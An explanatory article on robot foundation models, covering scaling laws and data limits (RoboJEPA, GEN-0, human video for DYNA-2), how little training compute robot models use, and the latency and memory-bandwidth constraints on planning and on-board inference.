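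The comparison with π0.5 can't show which approach is better, because the two models were tested and trained differently. π0.5 received a written instruction, and Zholus and colleagues suspect that it failed at lifting because words such as "lift" are rare in its fine-tuning data, DROID. RoboJEPA received no written instruction. Its control problem was also easier, because its planner kept the gripper's orientation fixed and waited for each movement to finish, whereas π0.5 controlled all the joints 15 times a second. But π0.5 had been fine-tuned specifically for this robot platform, while DROID made up only a small part of RoboJEPA's training data. Comparing the different sizes of RoboJEPA is more informative, because they all used the same goals and planner.

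### What the floor consists of

Zholus and colleagues think that their models have nearly exhausted the recordings. They expect further progress to require more, and more varied, robot data rather than only larger models. That would make data the limit. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, show how a shortage of data can look like an irreducible error. Their formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h), with h = a/N^p + b/T^q + c·N^r/D^s

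N is the number of parameters, D the number of different training examples and T the number of examples seen, counting repeats. L₀ is the error of a model that has learned nothing, and the lowercase letters are constants. The three parts of h represent the effects of too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its examples that don't hold elsewhere. More compute can shrink the first two parts, but with a fixed set of examples, a larger model increases the third.

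Suppose E is 0.1, L₀ is 1, h = 1/√N + √(N/D), and training time is unlimited, so that the middle part disappears. N is in millions of parameters and D is in hours of recordings. With 10,000 hours, the best model size is 100 million parameters, which gives h = 0.2 and an error of 0.25. A model with 10 billion parameters would have an error of 0.55. With a million hours, the best size is a billion parameters and the error falls to 0.15. Researchers who had only the 10,000 hours could easily mistake 0.25 for the irreducible error.

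In tests on images, physics simulations and text, this formula predicted results at larger scales better than the alternatives in 16 of 18 cases. None of the tests involved robots, and Bryant and Liu warn that the fitted constants hold for only one training recipe.

RoboJEPA's floor could have other causes as well. Its predictor gives only a single answer, its frozen encoder may leave out something the predictor needs, and some events are truly unpredictable. The paper's conclusion says the models went through the recordings several times, but an appendix describes the runs as a single pass. A direct test would be to train the same models on half of the recordings. If the floor rose, data would be at least part of the limit.

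### Scaling laws for games and robot policies

RoboJEPA's curve describes one design, and other designs can have quite different curves. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on up to 8.6 years of recordings of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Some were world models, which predicted the next frame, and others were policies, which predicted the player's next action. Both followed the same kinds of power law as language models.

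The researchers also worked out how best to divide additional compute between a larger model and more data. The table shows the best split for ten times as much compute.

| Model and input | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per frame | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| World model, 540 tokens per frame | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Policy, 540 tokens per frame | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
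| Policy, one list of features per frame | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

All four used the same type of transformer, so the right balance depends on the encoder and the task. A team that copied the balance from language models could see its results flatten early and wrongly blame the transformer. But the figures are rough. For the world model with 540 tokens, a different curve fit gives 6.0 and 1.7 instead of 4.2 and 2.3.

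Pearce and colleagues measured prediction error rather than success. They justify this with older results from simple video games, where models with lower error almost always earned a higher reward. There was much less evidence for robots before 2025. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) examined 327 papers and found that success rates generally followed power laws, improving with data, model size and compute. But only 13 percent of the papers contained a scaling study, and just one varied compute.

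Generalist later reported scaling laws for GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes models that learned from 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. That is about 40 times as many hours with recorded actions as RoboJEPA had. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to benefit. The company fitted the error after fine-tuning on a task to

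L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants for each task. Real robots also succeeded more often after more pretraining, including when they had only 5.6 hours of data for the task itself.

Generalist's formula sets no minimum error, so it implies that enough data would remove all error. That can't be exactly right, because two people may button the same shirt in different ways, and no model could always predict which way they will use. The formula may still work well within the measured range. All these results come from the company, which sells the technology. It reports compute relative to its own 7-billion-parameter model instead of in FLOP.

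Generalist AI concludes that robotics is "no longer limited by data". It collects over 10,000 new hours of data a week, so the claim is reasonable if it means that a well-funded company can now gather what it needs. But data is still a limit if performance keeps rising predictably with more of it. The billion-parameter models show that model size can also be a limit, because a small model can't make use of 270,000 hours of data. A large model may gain little from its size if it has only a few thousand hours.

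### How little compute robot models use

Robot models have used much less training compute than language models. As of 6 August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1 percent as much as frontier models in other fields. It got this ratio by comparing a trend line through 14 leading robot models with one through frontier models on that date. The true ratio could be quite different. The 90 percent interval for the robot trend alone ran from about 6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI left out models such as Gemini Robotics because it could not estimate their compute well enough.

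The 1 percent figure overstates the effort that went into robotics in one way, because Epoch AI counted the full training of any language or vision model that a robot controller builds on. The largest amount of robot-specific training it found was about 10^23 FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. It estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the language model Grok 4, about 5,000 times as much. The figure understates the effort in another way, because it excludes compute used to generate training data. NVIDIA's largest Cosmos world model took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Cosmos models supplied training data for GR00T N1.

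The more recent RoboJEPA used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP in its largest run, not counting the encoder. That is about the same as the largest robot-specific run Epoch AI had found 14 months earlier. Companies with much larger collections of recordings may have used far more since then.

Epoch AI thinks the gap probably reflects a lack of robot data, and perhaps hardware limits, rather than a lack of access to compute. Several of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train frontier language models and could have used more compute if it had seemed worthwhile. This inference is sensible, but it rests on the opinions of robotics experts, not on an experiment. RoboJEPA's results fit the explanation, since its error was close to the floor at less than a thousandth of the compute of a frontier language model. Large models may also respond too slowly, which gives developers another reason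 to keep robot models small. Epoch AI notes that if data is the main constraint, new sources of data could lead to rapid progress because the compute to use them already exists.

### Sources of robot data

The most direct source of robot training data is teleoperation, in which people steer robots by remote control. The recordings contain exactly the movements a robot has to learn, but collecting them is slow. As Sartor and Thompson point out, a robot can produce at most 24 hours of data a day, and each hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time.

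People can collect data faster without a robot, for example with hand-held grippers that record their own movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* presents a VLA that the Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. Ordinary first-person video is even cheaper to collect. *DreamDojo* attributes the poor generalisation of earlier world models to a shortage of robot data with recorded actions, so its developers turned to human video. But a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't copy all the ways a person holds a mug.

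Developers can use compute to generate training data by running thousands of simulated kitchens at once. But simulated wet mugs don't slip exactly like real ones, so more compute can't fully make up for a shortage of real-world data.

To compare these sources, developers would like to know how much of one can replace another, such as how many hours of human video can replace one hour of teleoperation. Published studies mostly measure how much a robot improves when more human data are added to the same robot data, which is simpler to measure.

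*LAPT-Scale* (2026) did this for three tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials each. It labelled the same human videos in several ways, including by tracking people's hands and by having a network infer a code for each action, as the first Genie did. In simulation, *Nexus-VLA* (2026) varied the number of human demonstrations and kept the amount of training fixed.

Dyna Robotics ran the largest experiment, training versions of DYNA-2 on different amounts of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, gives the scores on 14 tasks after further training with robot data.

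| Study | Human data | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| *LAPT-Scale*, inferred actions | 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours | 55%, 63%, 80% and 85% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, tracked hands | 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours | 55%, 58%, 75% and 55% |
| *Nexus-VLA* | About 5,400 and 21,400 demonstrations | 77.2% and 80.5% |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours | 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% |

Performance does not improve by a fixed amount for each added hour of data. In *LAPT-Scale*, 5,000 hours of video added 30 percentage points with one kind of label and nothing with another. Results on individual tasks varied even more. With tracked hands, success at a task with a cup rose from 50 to 100 percent and then fell to 40 percent as the data grew, so some of the differences between rows may be noise.

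Adding human video to robot data can also hurt performance. *UniWAM* (2026) trained models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without an equal amount of human video. Below 1,000 hours of robot data, the human video made the robot worse at unfamiliar tasks. From 1,000 hours it helped, and the benefit grew with the dataset. The paper suggests that a model trained on a small dataset can't generalize across the differences between human hands and grippers. If so, human video can supplement robot data but can't fully replace it.

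*EgoScale* (2026) reported a human-to-robot scaling law in February, six months before Dyna Robotics said that DYNA-2 demonstrated the first one. *EgoScale* pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, and their error in predicting people's movements fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the hours. Robots that started from the models with lower error also completed more of their tasks.

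Prediction error can fall very slowly while success rises quickly. According to the website gmagazine, DYNA-2's error on human video follows

error = 0.0691 · D^(−0.018)

where D is the number of hours. Ten times as much video then lowers the error by only 4 percent, and going from 1,000 hours to a million lowers it by 12 percent. Over the same range, the average score on the 14 tasks rose from 20 to 53 percent. Turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0 percent up to 100,000 hours and reached 90 percent at a million. As with RoboJEPA and the bag of flour, a smooth curve for the error did not reveal when a particular skill would appear.

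Another million hours of similar video may also help less than a smaller amount from new places. Sartor and Thompson summarise a 2024 study of robot policies by Lin and colleagues, which found that the variety of objects and environments mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Generalist likewise reports that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. The household robot would probably learn more from an hour in each of a thousand kitchens than from a thousand hours in one.

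### Better algorithms without a new architecture

Developers can also get more out of the same compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a sixth each year. At that rate, two and a half years of progress would be equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, which is the size of the gap Epoch AI found between robot and frontier models. But the estimate is for AI in general, and robot learning may improve at a different rate.

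In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, the gap between robot and frontier models is smaller than Epoch AI estimated. Kaplan's account is also evidence against the simplest compute view, that progress comes mainly from ever larger training runs. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which new methods work.

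Many better algorithms leave the type of network unchanged, so algorithmic progress doesn't necessarily support the architecture view. Developers can select better data, adjust the learning rate (the size of each training step) or divide compute differently between model size and data. Pearce and colleagues recount that early work on language models recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but a later analysis showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportions. Developers who followed the later advice got better results from the same transformer architecture.

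RoboJEPA contains similar improvements. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the training and then reduced it to zero, so one long run could supply results for many amounts of compute. They also normalised some of the numbers inside the attention step, which kept training stable in large models. The normalisation is a small change to the network, which remains a transformer. The longer rollouts changed the training objective, so they are an architectural change only if the objective counts as part of the architecture.

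Making a method six times as efficient is equivalent to replacing C with 6C in the scaling law. With the ordinary power law for DROID, this removes about 24 percent of the error above the floor but leaves the floor unchanged. The longer rollouts, which changed the objective, lowered the floor itself. New recordings could also lower the floor if missing data contributes to it. A more efficient method would let developers reach RoboJEPA's present floor with less compute, but it would not teach the model how a wet mug slips if the recordings contain no wet mugs.

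## Computing fast enough to act

A robot with a well-trained model can still fail if the model responds too slowly. *RealtimeWAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with two existing world-action models, Fast-WAM and OpenWAM, which were made to run about 9 and 11 times as fast on the same graphics card without changing their trained weights. In simulation, where the scene normally waits for the model's answer, success hardly changed. In five tasks with a real robot, average success rose by 17 percentage points with Fast-WAM and 37 with OpenWAM. One task was to stack shuttlecocks on a moving conveyor belt, and success was much lower when the model took more than about 90 milliseconds (ms) to respond. Before the speedup, Fast-WAM had averaged 214 ms per response in the simulated tests and OpenWAM 673 ms. Since the trained weights stayed the same, the gains show that run-time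 compute had been a limit in the real tasks.

### A delay budget

Suppose the household robot issues 20 commands a second, or one every 50 ms, and uses a new camera frame for each. The arm carries out one command while the computer prepares the next, so everything except the arm's movement has to fit into 50 ms. The times in this example are invented.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Capturing the frame and sending it to the computer | 10 ms |
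| Turning the frame into features | 12 ms |
| Searching: one round of five predictions, at 4 ms each | 20 ms |
| Sending the command and starting the motors | 8 ms |
| Total | 50 ms |

A second round of search would raise the total to 70 ms and cut the rate to 14 commands a second. With ten rounds, the total would be 230 ms and the rate about four commands a second. That may be fast enough to carry a mug across a quiet kitchen. But if the mug slips out of the gripper, it falls about 1 centimetre in 50 ms and 26 centimetres in 230 ms.

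### How the cost of search multiplies

The total amount of computation in a search is

cost = candidate sequences × prediction steps × search rounds × cost per prediction

On the real arm, RoboJEPA's planner considers 4,096 sequences of five steps in each of ten rounds, or 204,800 predictions per plan. The first plan takes 15 rounds. Zholus and colleagues report that a billion-parameter version takes about 93 ms to predict one step for 16 candidates on an H200, a data-centre GPU (graphics processor). At that speed, a single H200 would need about 20 minutes for a ten-round plan.

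The researchers therefore connected the robot to a GPU cluster. Candidates can run in parallel, but each prediction step depends on the previous one, and each round depends on the best candidates from the last, so fifty predictions must run one after another. If 256 GPUs handled 16 candidates each, the plan would still take about 4.7 seconds. Zholus and colleagues say that their 8-billion-parameter model takes several seconds on the cluster, so it doesn't run in real time. The robot carries out two steps of each plan, or about 0.4 seconds of movement at the model's normal rate, and stands still while the cluster computes the next plan.

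Search is much faster with a small model and a simple task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that three planners took 18 to 21 ms on a desktop graphics card to choose an action for swinging up a simulated two-jointed pendulum. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and work by Zhang and colleagues show that planning at several timescales also reduces the computation needed.

### Learning to propose plans

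H-JEPA's own planner starts with many random action sequences and improves them through dozens of small adjustments, which took about 97 percent of the running time on longer tasks. A robot that has carried hundreds of mugs shouldn't have to start every search from random movements, so in *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to propose plans for H-JEPA.

WARP-JEPA replaces nearly all of these adjustments. A network at the top level proposes 32 plans, and each lower level proposes 16 ways to reach the next subgoal. The unchanged world model predicts the results, and the system picks the best proposal at each level. The table compares the two methods on two-level models and gives the time for a complete attempt on one H200.

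| Simulated task | Success with search | Success with proposals | Time with search | Time with proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block (Push-T) | 40.8% | 64.7% | 25.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Crossing four rooms | 83.3% | 100% | 45.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Walking through a maze (AntMaze) | 45.3% | 78.7% | 78.9 s | 5.7 s |
| Moving a cube | 48.0% | 74.0% | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |

Less search gave better results partly because a long search can exploit errors in the world model. On Push-T, Li and colleagues compared the model's predicted distance from the goal at the end of different plans. It was 17 for plans from the search, 74 for the learned proposals and 215 for recorded expert actions. The search's plans looked far better than an expert's but often didn't work. The proposal networks avoid many such plans because their training also rewards similarity to recorded actions.

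The world model still improved performance. In one experiment on Push-T, the robot succeeded in 19 percent of attempts with a single learned proposal and in 48 percent when the world model chose among 32. When the model chose among 32 random plans instead, the robot failed all 150 attempts.

Each world model needs its own proposal networks, and each network takes up to a few hours to train. The networks also can't correct a bad world model. With a four-level model of Push-T, neither method succeeded more than about 1 percent of the time. All the tests were simulated, so they don't show how well learned proposals would cover the situations in a real kitchen.

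### Acting while the model computes

Most policies avoid search and predict a block of actions at once. This raises the command rate without making the robot see more often. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) presents a controller for a robotic endoscope that takes 70 ms to process an image and produces 20 actions from it. In theory, it could supply about 285 commands a second, but it processes only about 14 images a second. If a robot executes a block of 50 actions at 20 commands a second before looking again, it acts on one image for 2.5 seconds. A mug that starts to tip after the first command could hit the floor before the robot processes another image.

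The robot can also compute the next block while it carries out the current one. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes a policy that takes 200.6 ms to compute each block on a Jetson Orin NX, a small on-board computer. The robot keeps moving for all but 0.6 ms of that time, so it stays close to its target of 20 commands a second. Its movements are smooth, but they are based on information that is at least 200 ms old.

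Developers can also pair a fast controller with a slower process that reasons or looks ahead. In *GlanceWAM* (2026), a world-action model with 1.6 billion parameters produces 16 actions in 48 ms on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. Predicting what the future should look like takes another 479 ms, but this runs in the background and the controller uses the latest prediction available. Running the controller without waiting for new predictions changed the success rate by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

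One model can also do both jobs at different rates. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a system for drones, takes 51 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin to produce an action and 165 ms to produce an action with a three-sentence description of the scene. If every action had to wait for the description, the drone could make only six decisions a second instead of almost 20. For the household robot, the slow process might choose which mug to fetch while the fast one keeps the coffee level. This division works as long as the slow process's choice stays valid for longer than it takes to produce, but it may fail if someone takes the mug away.

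### What fits on the robot

A robot that depends on a remote computer stops working properly when the connection fails, and its owner may not want video of their home sent to a server. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore timed 18 open models, one of them in two versions, on two chips that can run on board, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. Ten of the 19 configurations produced actions fast enough for 20 commands a second on the Jetson, and nine did on the AMD chip. These rates count every action separately when a model produces a block of them at once.

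Parameter count explained at most 15 percent of the variation in response time. How a model produces actions mattered far more, as these results from the Jetson show.

| Model | Parameters | Time per response | Actions per response | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 0.08 s | 30 | 3 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 0.12 s | 16 | 7 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | 6.3 s | 8 | 790 ms |

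X-VLA and GR00T N1.7 use flow matching, which refines a whole block of actions in a few steps. VLA-0 instead writes actions as numbers, one token at a time, and needs 208 tokens for eight actions. For each token, the Jetson has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, that is 7.5 gigabytes. The Jetson can read at most 273 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 27 ms and the whole response at least 5.7 seconds, close to the measured time.

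This slowness is a disadvantage of the token-by-token loop, separate from the accumulating errors that LeCun criticises. All three models use transformers, so the slowness comes from the system design rather than the network type.

Memory also explains why a chip's advertised speed can mislead. The table adds a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090, for comparison.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
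|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | 258 | 273 GB/s | 130 W |
| Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 59 | 256 GB/s | 120 W |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W |

The Jetson can do more arithmetic than the RTX 5090, a desktop card, but reads memory less than a sixth as fast. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculated that one model would take at least 108 ms to respond on the RTX 5090 and at least 340 ms on the Jetson. At maximum power, each response would use about 62 joules on the RTX 5090 and about 44 on the Jetson, so the faster chip would use more of a robot's battery for the same number of decisions.

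*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0, a VLA with about 3 billion parameters, at 19 responses a second on the Jetson. The part of π0 that generates actions does about 54 arithmetic operations for every byte it reads, but the Jetson could do about 945 in the time it takes to read one byte. Most of the Jetson's arithmetic units would therefore be idle during this stage, and doubling their number would not make it faster.

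Storing each weight in fewer bits leaves less data to read from memory. On the Jetson, Xu and colleagues combined this with better software and made π0.5 run 7.2 times as fast and GR00T N1.7 run 2.6 times as fast. The fastest software worked for only these two of the 18 models. As the other stages sped up, preparing the images on the CPU grew from 12 to 39 percent of GR00T's response time.

A smaller model also saves memory and time. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a model that needs less than a gigabyte of memory and responds 32 times a second, though on an RTX 4090 desktop card. Developers can also use distillation, in which a faster network learns to reproduce the output of a slower one. Flash-WAM uses it to reduce the number of refinement steps in a world-action model. Developers can sometimes remove steps without retraining. When GlanceWAM used one step instead of ten to look ahead, its pictures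 changed visibly, but its success rate fell only from 71.5 to 71.2 percent.

### Remote computers and interactive worlds

Some robots still rely on remote hardware. *Motubrain* (2026) runs a world-action model on cloud GPUs at 11 responses a second, after optimisations that barely affected success. Running the model remotely means the chip's power consumption constrains the robot less, but the network adds delay. A robot carrying hot coffee also needs an onboard controller that can at least stop safely if the connection drops.

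Interactive video worlds also run remotely. At 24 frames a second, Genie 3 has about 42 ms to generate each frame. A chatbot's server can handle other users' requests while one user reads, but a server running a generated world must produce each frame on time throughout the session. When Google released Project Genie in January, it limited each world to 60 seconds and offered access only to adults in the United States who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan. Rivas and colleagues also list delayed control of characters among the prototype's problems. They don't give the cost of a session. If each session occupied four chips that rent for $3 an hour each, 10,000 hours of practice for a robot policy would cost $120,000.

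Searching with such a model would take far more computation than practising in it. RoboJEPA's planner makes 204,800 predictions of 0.2 seconds each for a single plan. With a video generator that ran exactly in real time, those predictions would amount to more than 11 hours of video.

### Faster chips or better design

Faster chips would close only a small part of this gap. A single H200 would have to be about 3,000 times as fast to finish RoboJEPA's search in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to carry out a plan. If chips doubled in speed every two years, that would take about 23 years, assuming all the work sped up equally. But Zholus and colleagues estimate that doubling the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, would have made their original software at most 1.21 times as fast. Removing delays between operations and combining small operations made it 2.2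 times as fast on the same GPU.

A change to the search could save far more. If a network proposed 32 good plans for RoboJEPA, as WARP-JEPA does for H-JEPA, and the world model checked each one once, planning would take 160 predictions instead of 204,800. The billion-parameter version could make those predictions in a little under a second on one H200, or about half a second on two. Faster hardware or software could close the remaining gap. Zholus and colleagues haven't tried this, though they name the lack of learned proposals as a limitation of their planner. The saving would be smaller if real kitchens required many more proposals.

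Measured speedups support the same conclusion. RealtimeWAM starts generating actions before it has finished processing the camera image, reuses features from parts of the picture that haven't changed, and does less computation for large movements than for small, precise ones. These changes made Fast-WAM about 4 times and OpenWAM about 7 times as fast as versions that already used standard software optimisations. By comparison, moving from the Jetson to a desktop card with more than four times its maximum power would make the rover's model at most about three times as fast.

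So for robots that search, the main limit on speed is system design, and redesign has already removed much of that limit in simulation. Policies that predict blocks of actions are often fast enough on current on-board chips, and faster memory would be the most useful hardware improvement for them. But Fast-WAM's 24 ms and OpenWAM's 63 ms were measured on an RTX 4090. On-board chips have slower memory, so OpenWAM could still miss the conveyor task's 90 ms limit on one.
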